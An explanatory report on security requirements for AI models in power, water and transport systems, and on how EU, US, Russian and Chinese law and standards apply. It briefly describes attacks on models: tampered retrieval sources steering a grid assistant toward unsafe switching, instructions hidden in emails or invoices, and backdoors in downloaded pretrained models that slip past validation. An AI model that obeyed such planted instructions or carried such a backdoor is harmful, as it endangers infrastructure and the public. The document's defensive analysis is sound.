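# Security requirements for AI models in critical infrastructure: data quality, trusted components and protected development

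## What AI does in power, water and transport systems, and how it can fail

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm the public, such as electricity, gas, water, transport and communications, though the exact definition varies between laws. An operator is the organisation that runs one of these systems and is responsible for it. Operators have long used statistical models to forecast demand and plan maintenance. Many now use or are exploring machine learning, in which a program works out its rules from past data instead of using rules an engineer wrote. Some are also trying large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

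The harm a wrong output can do depends mostly on where the model is used and what its output can affect. A forecasting error that may cost money when it appears on an office screen can open a valve when it occurs inside a controller.

### From the sensor to the office

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers, controllers and sensors that monitor and operate physical equipment. Engineers commonly describe it with the Purdue model, which has numbered levels from the equipment in the field up to the company's offices. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cyber security agencies, used those levels in joint guidance with seven other agencies to sort the ways AI is used at industrial sites.

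| Level | What sits there | What AI does there |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and the actuators that move valves and switches | Field devices supply the readings that models learn from and later work on |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that each regulate one process | Lightweight pretrained models in some modern controllers spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | The software and screens through which control-room staff watch and command a process | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
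| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems covering a whole site, including historians (databases of past readings) | Models predict which equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Language models help with paperwork and planning; other models search office and plant data for intruders |

The agencies describe these uses as established or potential but name no sites. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90 per cent of the state's electric load, is one operator that has named its tools. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two machine-learning tools in current use, both of which produce output for a person to read. One forecasts how much charge batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, and the other detects anomalies in market prices.

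Predictive models tend to sit at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data copied out of the plant. This separation protects the plant well as long as data only flows outward. The agencies prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in. This prevents a compromised model in the office from sending commands to the plant, though its output can still mislead people.

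The separation seems to be weakening. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, reports that early adopters are moving AI into the control of equipment, and that some are exploring agents (programs that take actions on their own) in battery, solar and wind farms. Lee gives no numbers and runs Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial networks, so these claims warrant some caution. But CISA and ASD's ACSC also observe that some OT devices now come with AI built in, and that the AI may need an internet connection to function. An operator can therefore acquire AI at level 1 by replacing an old controller.

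### Advising, controlling and protecting

In most of the uses in the table, the model only gives advice. For example, it predicts that a pump will fail, and a person decides what to do. Such uses are often harmless. The joint guidance includes a fictional assessment of a model meant to warn of generator failures 30 days ahead, cutting downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early. This seems to understate the danger, because a failure that the model misses can destroy the generator, and missed failures do most damage where staff have stopped looking for the signs themselves. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies warn that people who rely on AI may miss what it misses and lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Frequent false alarms also distract staff and can lead to needless shutdowns.

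An AI system that only gives advice can also lead to unsafe actions, even though a human formally makes the decision. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes a hypothetical grid operator whose language-model assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of those sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired person with little time accepts it.

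When a model controls equipment, its output goes straight to the machine. Kaspersky's *AI for critical infrastructure*, a security vendor's short account of the field, breaks this feedback loop into four steps: assess the state of the equipment, generate a control action, apply it, and assess the new state. Because the loop then repeats, errors can build on themselves. Suppose a model at a waterworks sets the chlorine dose from a sensor that has stuck at a low reading. The model raises the dose, the reading stays low, and the model raises the dose again. A model can also fail by producing a correct output too late for the controller to use, and a wrong output that is applied quickly may cause damage before anyone in the control room notices. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, and to keep a way to revert to conventional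 automation or manual operation.

A safety function is an automatic action that keeps equipment in a safe state or returns it to one, such as a trip that disconnects an overloaded line or a train's emergency brake. AI might carry out such a function itself, supply information to it, or help engineers design it. These functions have the least tolerance for error, and engineers grade them by safety integrity levels, which limit how often they may fail. The agencies doubt that AI in general is reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial settings. They write that language models in particular "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Language models can invent plausible falsehoods, and they usually include some randomness, so the same input may produce different responses.

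A model's role can change without anyone deciding that it should. If an engineer connects a maintenance model's risk score to a routine that automatically reduces the load on a machine, a model that was used only for advice is now used to control the machine, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

AI that defends the network can fill more than one of these roles. It learns what ordinary traffic looks like and flags departures from it. It is advising when it alerts an analyst, but if it cuts a suspicious connection by itself, it is acting on the plant's own network, and a false alarm could separate the control room from the equipment. This helps to explain why the UK's National Cyber Security Centre holds, in *One does not simply defend agentically*, that defenders cannot use AI in the same way attackers can. An attacker loses little when an automated attempt fails. According to Thapa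 and colleagues, a defender first needs adequate speed, few false positives, explanations, logs and human validation.

### Safety and security

Engineers distinguish functional safety from security. Functional safety means protecting people and property from harm when equipment or its controls fail. Security means protecting data, software and equipment against deliberate interference and unauthorised access. An ageing relay that sticks is a safety problem, even though nobody attacked it. A thief who copies a customer list breaches security without endangering anyone. An intruder who changes a reading or setting on which safe operation depends causes both kinds of problem.

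Security has three classic aims: confidentiality, which keeps information from people who should not see it; integrity, which guards against improper changes; and availability, which means that information and systems are there when needed. Office IT often puts confidentiality first, but OT usually puts it last, because altered or missing data can do more harm than leaked data. An outsider who changes or blocks the pressure reading from a gas main may cause an explosion or a shutdown, while one who only sees the reading learns a single number.

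Secrecy still has some value. CISA and ASD's ACSC single out network diagrams, logic diagrams and asset lists as data that stay valuable to an attacker for years. They note that AI adds a further risk, because a voltage reading is normally of interest only briefly, but a model trained on many such readings may retain their patterns and so keep them exposed for longer.

Measures that improve security can make a physical system less safe. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) recommends that organisations isolate affected systems automatically, because AI-driven intrusions move faster than people do. This is sound advice for a customer portal, but isolating a controller that is regulating a boiler could be dangerous. An operator would have to know beforehand what the boiler does when its controller stops sending signals.

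### The life of a model, and where trouble gets in

A hypothetical electricity company illustrates the stages. It owns 2,000 transformers, the devices that change voltage between parts of a grid (not the neural-network design of the same name). It has five years of hourly readings, 87.6 million in all, and a record of 40 failures. It wants a model that advises on which transformers to maintain first. To save time, its engineers download a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on other data, and train it further on the company's readings. The finished model gives maintenance planners a ranked list and does not control any equipment.

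Sensors in substations send the readings to a data historian, from which the engineers export them. Errors can enter by accident when a sensor sticks or a technician records the wrong date for a failure, and an old substation may store its data in a format nobody can read. An intruder who can write to the historian can cause the same problems through data poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Training also requires gathering the readings in one place, which makes them easier for a thief to find.

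CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish between buying a finished AI system, building one in house and customising an existing one. They say in-house development gives complete control over design and implementation, which is only partly true. Thapa and colleagues include data sources, labelling, preprocessing code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), software libraries, hardware, cloud services and update channels in the AI supply chain, and hardly any operator produces all of these itself. A supplier's mistakes, or intruders in its systems, can compromise what the operator receives. The electricity company's download might contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. Any other operator that downloaded the same file would have the same flaw.

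The development environment is the set of machines, accounts, tools and stored files that engineers use to prepare data and to build, train and test a model. An attacker who breaks into it can edit the code or replace the trained weights without having to poison the training data.

The company then tests the model. The agencies recommend starting on infrastructure built for testing, then moving to realistic equipment outside live operation, and only then going into production. This is good practice, but ordinary tests can miss problems. Thapa and colleagues point out that a model with a backdoor may pass standard validation if the test data never contain the trigger. Test data taken from the same faulty historian as the training data will also tend to make the model's mistakes look correct.

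In use, the model depends on live readings, which can be wrong or falsified just as the historical readings could. It also drifts, losing accuracy as operating conditions move away from those in the training data. For example, the company might buy a new make of transformer, or a run of hot summers might load the existing ones more heavily. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but this reopens every earlier point of entry, often with less scrutiny than the first time. The model's advice also affects the data used to train its successor. If planners repair a transformer because the model ranked it high, and it then runs for years, they cannot tell from the records whether the repair prevented a failure or was unnecessary.

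### The families of requirements

Each of these openings calls for its own safeguards. Kaspersky gives a compact version of the resulting list:

- Training data should be accurate, complete, secure and free of bias.
- Developers should work in protected environments, use only trusted software, and avoid ready-made products from untrusted third parties.
- Someone should check every model for undeclared functions, and developers should encrypt the trained model's code.
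- Testing should follow a set method, with outside experts for the models whose weaknesses pose the greatest threats.
- A control system needs a procedure for handing over to a person or to a conventional program.

The page is a serviceable overview of the subject, but it comes from a company that invites readers to seek its advice. It contains no real cases or thresholds, and no guidance on how complete the data must be when there are only 40 failures to learn from, or on what would make a supplier trusted. Encryption is also only a partial answer, since it hides a model from thieves but does not protect against changes made before the model was encrypted.

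Voluntary guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC goes further, saying operators should demand from suppliers a bill of materials (a machine-readable list of a system's components), a clear policy on whether the supplier may train on the operator's data, and the ability to switch AI features off. Lee would also have operators ask, when signing a contract, whether the plant could still run if the supplier suddenly went out of business.

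### Attacks made with AI and attacks on AI

Attacks that use AI are easy to confuse with attacks on AI. An intruder can use AI as a tool against a system that contains none, whereas an attack on AI targets a model, its data or its suppliers.

Recent official warnings mostly concern attacks made with AI. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by the UK's NCSC on 24 November 2026, describes a marked rise in such attacks since September. Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that they exploit old weaknesses. Attackers now use automated tools that search exhaustively, learn from each failure and cost little to run. The NCSC said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

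On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. It counts government and law enforcement among these sectors. (The FBI writes "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order requires it, as Skinner explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).) The intrusions it describes range from reconnaissance to data theft and stop short of disrupting physical equipment such as power lines, but stolen data can help attackers do that. According to Lee, one hostile group spent months mapping the control loops of US infrastructure, and another attacked Polish energy systems in December 2025, including the software that manages renewable generation. Lee's account of the Polish attack doesn't mention the attackers using AI.

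The same FBI warning covers attacks on organisations' own AI tools. Attackers can hide instructions in an email or an invoice, and a tool that reads the document may carry them out. The FBI advises that no system that reads untrusted material should be able to change records or settings without human validation. The electricity company's model reads numbers, so hidden instructions would not affect it, and an attacker would have to go through the readings, the download or the development environment instead. AI could help with that too. The NCSC notes that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. If that key opens the server where the company keeps its model weights, an attacker who used AI to find it could then attack the model.

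## Establish which laws and standards apply

Before checking a model, an operator has to know which documents are legally binding. A document is binding when a legislature or an authorised regulator has given it legal force. A voluntary standard can also become binding if a contract, licence or law requires it. A document's title does not reliably show whether it is binding or on whom. Breaching a US "reliability standard" for the power grid can lead to fines, while a "European standard" is voluntary unless made compulsory by other means. An EU "directive" requires governments to pass national laws, but a US "security directive" binds the pipeline company that receives it.

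In most cases, four facts determine which laws and standards apply: where the infrastructure is, whether a government has formally designated its operator as critical, what the AI system's output can affect, and who built the system. The hypothetical electricity company with 2,000 transformers will need to establish all four.

### The AI Act's test for infrastructure

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to "high-risk" systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, came into force on 27 July 2026 and changed the Act's test for these systems. It rewrote the definition that decides most infrastructure cases and moved the dates, so older summaries of the Act can mislead.

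A system can be high-risk because of its use (Annex III) or because it belongs to a regulated product (Annex I). Most utilities should start with point 2 of Annex III. It covers AI systems meant to serve as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list railways, aviation or oil pipelines.

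The next step is to check whether the operator is covered. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a system counts as high-risk in critical infrastructure only if a government has designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to designate these entities, according to the law firm DLA Piper, and one criterion is whether an incident would significantly disrupt an essential service. An operator can therefore look for a notice from its government.

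Annex III doesn't mention designation, so this condition is the Commission's reading. Oddly, it means a model that sets chlorine doses could be high-risk at a large waterworks but not at a small one that no government has designated. Designated operators don't have to tell suppliers their status, and may instead ask for high-risk compliance in their procurement documents.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, gives a new definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers them. New paragraphs in Article 6 exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. But a system whose failure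 would endanger health and safety still qualifies, so a supplier can't take a valve controller out of the category by selling it as an efficiency tool.

Recital 55 of the original Act adds that components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. A tool that monitors network traffic and alerts an analyst clearly fits the exclusion. If it also cuts connections by itself, it is harder to classify because its mistakes could endanger people, and an operator would be unwise to rely on the recital alone.

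The last exemption, in Article 6(3), covers listed systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task. McCann FitzGerald expects it to matter little here, since a system that directly protects infrastructure by definition does more than that.

### Examples that are hard to reconcile

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies the draft test to particular systems. It classifies as high-risk water-pressure sensors, controllers that adjust traffic lights and tools that spot overweight objects on weak bridges. It excludes from that category electricity demand forecasts, cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks and predictive maintenance of gas pipelines.

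Some of the distinctions are very fine. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check, because it then only enriches the decision. The same software could be used in both ways. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads the draft as holding that human involvement does not change a system's classification, which makes the second example even harder to defend. The Commission also does not treat a model that forecasts grid imbalances as high-risk, because the link to harm is indirect, although it accepts that the model's errors could affect grid stability and disrupt supply.

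The amended definition may not support that reasoning in every case, since its second half depends on whether a malfunction endangers people. The draft also came out two months before the amendment took effect. Even a final version would not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means. The examples are useful for an initial classification, and an operator with a borderline system should write down its own reasons for how it classifies the system.

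The electricity supplier's model is a borderline case, assuming the government has designated the company. The model ranks transformers for maintenance, so it resembles the pipeline tool that the Commission excludes. But the draft's six safety functions include detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise physical integrity if left unaddressed, and a failing transformer can catch fire. The presence of other safeguards seems to decide the matter. The Commission excludes predictive maintenance where it is one precaution among several and the existing safety systems work independently. So the model is probably outside the category while protective relays and routine inspections remain in place. The model could become high-risk if the company trusted it and stopped the inspections as a result.

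### Rail, aviation and machinery

The product route has two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. An operator would check a train's emergency-braking system, for example, against these conditions.

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as lifts and pressure equipment, though the Commission may limit those that duplicate the product's own law. Section B includes rail, civil aviation and motor vehicles. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to these products, and Articles 10 and 15 are not among them. The legislators expect the sector laws to include corresponding requirements "in due course", according to recital 27 in the Official Journal of the European Union. Until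 then, a railway has to rely on railway safety law for these requirements.

The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, which affects many pumps and compressors. For machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) obliges the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. For aviation, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes implementing rules. The aviation duty is weaker because the Commission could take a requirement into account and still depart from it.

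### What Articles 10 and 15 require

Article 10 requires providers to document where their training, validation and testing data came from and how they prepared it. They must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. They must also suit the geographical and functional setting in which the system will work. A model for power transformers trained only on readings from a cool, wet region would be suspect in a hot one. The Article sets no numerical threshold, and data quality standards are supposed to supply the methods.

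The Omnibus did not change these quality criteria. It moved the permission to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, for bias detection to a new Article 4a and extended it to more organisations. This permission will rarely matter for a model that processes voltage measurements.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must withstand faults and inconsistencies as far as possible, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. Providers of systems that keep learning must also deal with feedback loops. The Article's security provisions cover data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, inputs crafted to cause errors, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Security measures must be appropriate to the circumstances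 and the risks, which leaves much to judgement.

These duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An operator that buys a finished system is a deployer and has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months and make sure the input data it controls are relevant and representative. The electricity company trains a model for its own use, so it would be the provider if the model were high-risk. A deployer can become a provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by giving a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk before.

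The Omnibus also tightened the rules on suppliers. A high-risk provider and the third parties that supply its models, tools or components must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the provider will get. Breaking this rule can now bring a fine. Third parties that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the electricity company downloaded a specialised open-source pretrained model, the model's makers don't have to agree to provide information, access or help, so the company has to do all the checking itself.

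### The new dates

Obligations for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For Annex I products, they apply from 2 August 2028.

A high-risk system already in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Private operators therefore have a reason to install a system in November 2027 and leave its design alone, which is a bad incentive for software whose performance drifts. The amended text doesn't settle whether yearly retraining counts as a significant design change, so an operator that intends to retrain would be safer assuming that Articles 10 and 15 will eventually apply.

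### The supporting standards

Harmonised standards are meant to give technical meaning to terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative". These are European standards that the Commission requests and then lists in the Official Journal. Following one is voluntary, but a provider that does so is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, while other providers have to prove that they meet it.

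The standards are very late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. In October 2025, they adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They planned for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and for the standards to be ready by the last quarter of 2026.

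By October 2026, the EU's Official Journal had listed one harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, says the Commission announced the listing on 19 October. The standard covers quality management, meaning a provider's procedures, responsibilities and records. It gives no presumption that a particular dataset is good enough or that a model can resist an attack.

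The standards that would do so remained under development. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is one of the more advanced. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes its scope as covering the same list of attacks as Article 15 and offering objective criteria for judging technical solutions. The German standards body's entry for the draft, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that public comment closed on 15 July 2026. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public quality portal, lists both this draft and prEN 18283, on managing bias, as unfinished. The planned standards on datasets and robustness were also unfinished. If the standards arrive around the end of 2026, providers of Annex III systems will have about a year to apply them.

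Outsiders have had trouble seeing how this work proceeds. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make sure that the standards organisations work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). One person who complained to the Ombudsman had asked who employs the experts on the AI committee, and for the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups. This information matters to operators because the experts are in effect deciding what "appropriate" cybersecurity will mean. A waterworks, for example, has good reason to want to know whether most of them work for large software companies. Even reading a draft costs money, with DIN charging from €149.80 for the one on cybersecurity.

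### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

A model outside the high-risk category can still fall under other EU security law. The NIS2 Directive, through national legislation, requires medium-sized and large organisations in energy, transport, water and other sectors to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers. They must also send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. These duties cover an organisation's computer systems whether or not they contain AI, so the electricity company would have to protect the server holding its model weights even if the model were not high-risk.

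The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to design products securely, fix vulnerabilities and keep a bill of materials. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Omnibus repeats in the AI Act the rule that a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers it. The rule doesn't extend to accuracy or robustness. Standards are late here as well, and the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first one to 18 November 2026. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to a model that an operator builds purely for itself, because that model is not on the market.

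### Binding rules in the United States

The US has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Its binding rules for infrastructure protect computers and networks, and they apply to an AI model when it runs on a computer they cover.

The strictest rules apply to the power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and the federal energy regulator approves them. Violations can bring heavy fines. The standards cover the high-voltage grid and the generators connected to it, but largely leave out local distribution. Under the main test, a device is covered if its loss, failure or misuse would harm the operation of the grid within 15 minutes. AI that switches transmission lines would easily meet this test, unlike a list that helps planners choose next month's repairs.

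For the systems they cover, the standards require operators to control access, record the configuration, test changes, plan for supplier risks and protect sensitive information. On the more important systems, operators must also verify where new software came from and that nobody has altered it. These requirements are sensible for AI models too, but they fit imperfectly. It is unclear whether new weights count as a software change, though they can completely alter a model's behaviour. The standards also do not require training data to be accurate or representative.

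The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regulates pipelines and railways through security directives. It began issuing them for pipelines after a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its main fuel line in May 2021. Operators that receive a directive must separate operational technology from office networks, restrict access, monitor for intruders, patch their systems and report incidents. The directives expire and TSA renews them, usually for a year at a time, so an operator has to check the current text.

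Executive orders instruct federal agencies and don't directly bind private utilities, although agencies can pass on the orders' demands through contracts and regulations. A December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws but didn't repeal any, so operators still have to obey the laws of their states. Because the September 2026 order introduced the name "super intelligence," a compliance officer who searches new federal documents only for "artificial intelligence" may miss some of them.

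### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners on AI in operational technology, published in December 2025, is the most useful of the voluntary documents because its authors wrote it for industrial sites. It has four principles:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks, the need to train staff and the stages of secure development.
- Consider whether AI belongs in the plant at all, given the business case, the sensitivity of the data and the role of suppliers.
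- Establish governance and assurance, which means assigning responsibility, testing models continually and fitting AI into existing security procedures.
- Build in oversight and safeguards, so that people can see what the system is doing and it fails safely.

Nobody can fine an operator for ignoring these principles, but a court or an insurer could use them after an accident to judge what a careful operator would have done.

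The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance that US organisations widely follow. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which would adapt NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework to that field. The note only describes the planned profile, so an operator cannot assess a model against it.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile is further along, with a preliminary draft from December 2025. It extends NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks made with AI. NIST's guide to operational technology security, SP 800-82, covers the plant itself. Revision 3, from 2023, is the finished version, and revision 4 is a draft. Drafts show where practice is heading, but a contract should cite a finished edition by number and date, because the parties may otherwise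 disagree later about what they promised.

### ETSI's baseline

ETSI, a European standards body, published the technical specification TS 104 223 in 2025 and later turned this baseline into a full European standard, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover design, development, deployment, maintenance and the end of a system's life. Under the standard, developers should keep an inventory of their assets, secure their supply chain, document their data and models, and use dedicated development environments. They should also publish hashes of the model components they release, so that recipients can check that a file is the one the developer published.

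EN 304 223 is a European standard, but it isn't harmonised under the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15. An operator can still use it to question a supplier, and it was available while prEN 18282 was still a draft. Its main weakness for this purpose is that it covers AI systems of every kind, so it offers little on controllers, trips or manual operation.

### Russia and China

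Under Russian law, the duties depend on the facility. Federal Law 187-FZ requires organisations to categorise their critical information systems, and the "significant" ones must follow Order 239 of FSTEC, the federal service that regulates technical security. For new software in these systems, the order requires threat analysis, source code examination and fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it breaks). Kaspersky's advice to check models for "undeclared functions" echoes a long-standing term in Russian certification.

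FSTEC's Order 117, in force since March 2026, explicitly addresses AI, but it applies to state information systems. It requires protection for models and their training data, and forbids giving restricted information from these systems to the model's developer, even to improve the model. The national GOST standards, including GOST R 59276-2020 on trust in AI and GOST R 56939-2024 on secure software development, are generally voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

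In China, the Cybersecurity Law and the 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure bind the operators that the authorities identify. These operators must test their security every year and give preference to secure and trustworthy products. The government must review any purchase that might affect national security. Operators must also keep important data collected in China inside the country unless the authorities clear its export. An operator might therefore be unable to send its readings to a foreign supplier to train a model.

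China's detailed rules on training data were written for generative AI services offered to the public, not for critical infrastructure. The 2023 measures on generative AI require lawful sources and steps to make the data more accurate and diverse, but they exempt purely internal use. They are supported by GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard, as the "T" indicates. Under the standard, developers should reject a data source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful. Such numerical thresholds are rare, but this one would not detect faulty measurements, such as those from a stuck sensor.

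Russia and China both treat trust in a supplier partly as a matter of national control. Russia has pushed its significant facilities towards domestic software, and China's reviews consider whether politics could interrupt supply. Western operators also worry about dependence, but they can learn little about whether a model works from its supplier's nationality.

### Should the requirements be binding?

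The best argument for binding rules is that operators often don't follow good advice. Remedies were already available for nearly all the AI-driven attacks in the NCSC's November warning. The harm also falls largely on the public, so an operator that considers only its own losses will spend too little on prevention. A small water company also lacks the bargaining power to make a large supplier hand over a bill of materials, but a law such as the Cyber Resilience Act can impose that duty once for every customer.

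Cost is the main objection, and a serious one for small utilities, because much compliance work takes the same effort whatever the operator's size. If documenting one model takes an engineer six months, that is 0.5 per cent of a year's work for a team of 100 engineers and 10 per cent for a team of five. The same argument arose in the US in 2023, when the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Three states sued, two associations of water suppliers joined them, and the agency withdrew the policy within months.

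The EU allows smaller providers to use simplified documentation and sets lower maximum fines for them. Municipal utilities may not benefit. The Omnibus takes its definition of a small enterprise from a 2003 recommendation, and another article of that recommendation generally excludes enterprises with 25 per cent or more of their capital or votes held by public bodies.

Timing is another difficulty. More than 110 businesses lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing the high-risk rules, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Companies can be expected to resist regulation, but legislators also accepted that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This suggests that a legal duty works badly when nobody has yet settled how to meet it, though it doesn't show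 that binding rules are a mistake.

There is much truth in the complaint that AI standards were written for office IT. The AI Act's provisions on bias focus on discrimination between people, China's data thresholds concern harmful content, and ETSI's baseline makes no special provision for equipment that must keep running. NERC CIP and the TSA directives were written for plants, but they contain almost nothing on training data or model behaviour. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners covers both AI and plant operations, but it is voluntary.

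On balance, the case for legal requirements is strongest for basic security and suppliers' duties, where good practice is well established and a supplier can spread the cost over many customers. It is weaker for the quality of industrial training data, where there are still no agreed methods. An operator can bind a supplier to the relevant parts of the joint guidance without waiting for legislation by writing them into the purchase contract.

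| Jurisdiction | Document | Binding? | Data | Components and suppliers | Development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Relevant, representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible | Written agreements with suppliers; defences against tampered pretrained parts | Quality management and technical documentation |
| EU | NIS2 | Yes, through national law | Security of data, not its quality for training | Management of supplier risk | Security when buying, building and maintaining systems |
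| EU | Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, for manufacturers, mostly from December 2027 | Protection against access and tampering | Bill of materials; repair of vulnerabilities | Secure design |
| EU and beyond | ETSI TS 104 223 and EN 304 223 | No | Documented and protected | Secure supply chain; published hashes | Dedicated environments |
| US | NERC CIP | Yes, for the high-voltage grid | Protection of sensitive system information | Supplier risk plans; checks on software source and integrity | Testing and recording of changes |
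| US | TSA pipeline and rail directives | Yes, for operators that receive them | Nothing on training data | Patching and access control | Nothing specific to models |
| US and partners | Joint guidance on AI in operational technology | No | Protection of plant data; limits on suppliers' use of it | Bill of materials; ability to switch AI off | Secure development; tests outside live operation |
| US | NIST's Cyber AI Profile (draft) | No | Data as an asset to protect | Supply-chain risk | Security of AI systems over their life |
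| Russia | Law 187-FZ and FSTEC Order 239 | Yes, for significant facilities | Protection, not quality for training | Security requirements for software | Threat analysis, code analysis and fuzzing |
| Russia | FSTEC Order 117 | Yes, for state systems | Protected training data; no restricted data to developers | Trusted AI technologies | Protection of models |
| Russia | GOST R 59276 and 56939 | Usually no | General methods for trust in AI | Control of third-party code | Secure software development |
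| China | Cybersecurity Law and 2021 infrastructure regulations | Yes, for identified operators | Important data stay in China unless cleared for export | Preference for trusted products; national security review | Yearly security tests |
| China | 2023 generative AI measures | Yes, for services to the public | Lawful sources; steps to improve accuracy and diversity | Foundation models from lawful sources | Rules for labelling data |
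| China | GB/T 45654-2025 | No, recommended | Rejection of sources with over 5 per cent illegal or harmful content | Requirements for the models behind a service | Security of training and labelling |

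## Decide how strict the requirements must be

Many of these rules leave the operator to decide how much is enough, and the AI Act's high-risk category sorts systems into only two groups. The operator should therefore match the requirements for each model to the harm that a wrong output could do. Applying the strictest checks to every model would use up engineers' time on office tools, while applying modest checks to all of them would neglect the few models that can hurt people.

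### A procedure for setting the level

An operator can grade a model in four steps:

1. Name the worst credible outcome. Assume that the output is wrong at the worst moment, and consider false alarms as well as misses. Rare conditions such as storms count as credible.
2. Ask whether staff or a device without AI would stop the harm in time. A safeguard counts only if it can act soon enough and doesn't rely on the model for its information.
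3. Ask who might attack the system, what they would gain and what access they would need.
4. Set the level and record the reasons. Repeat the exercise whenever the model's connections, users or safeguards change.

No single standard prescribes this sequence, though safety engineers have long used the first two steps. They have tended to leave deliberate attacks to security specialists, but that may soon change. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, according to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a page from BSI, the British standards body.

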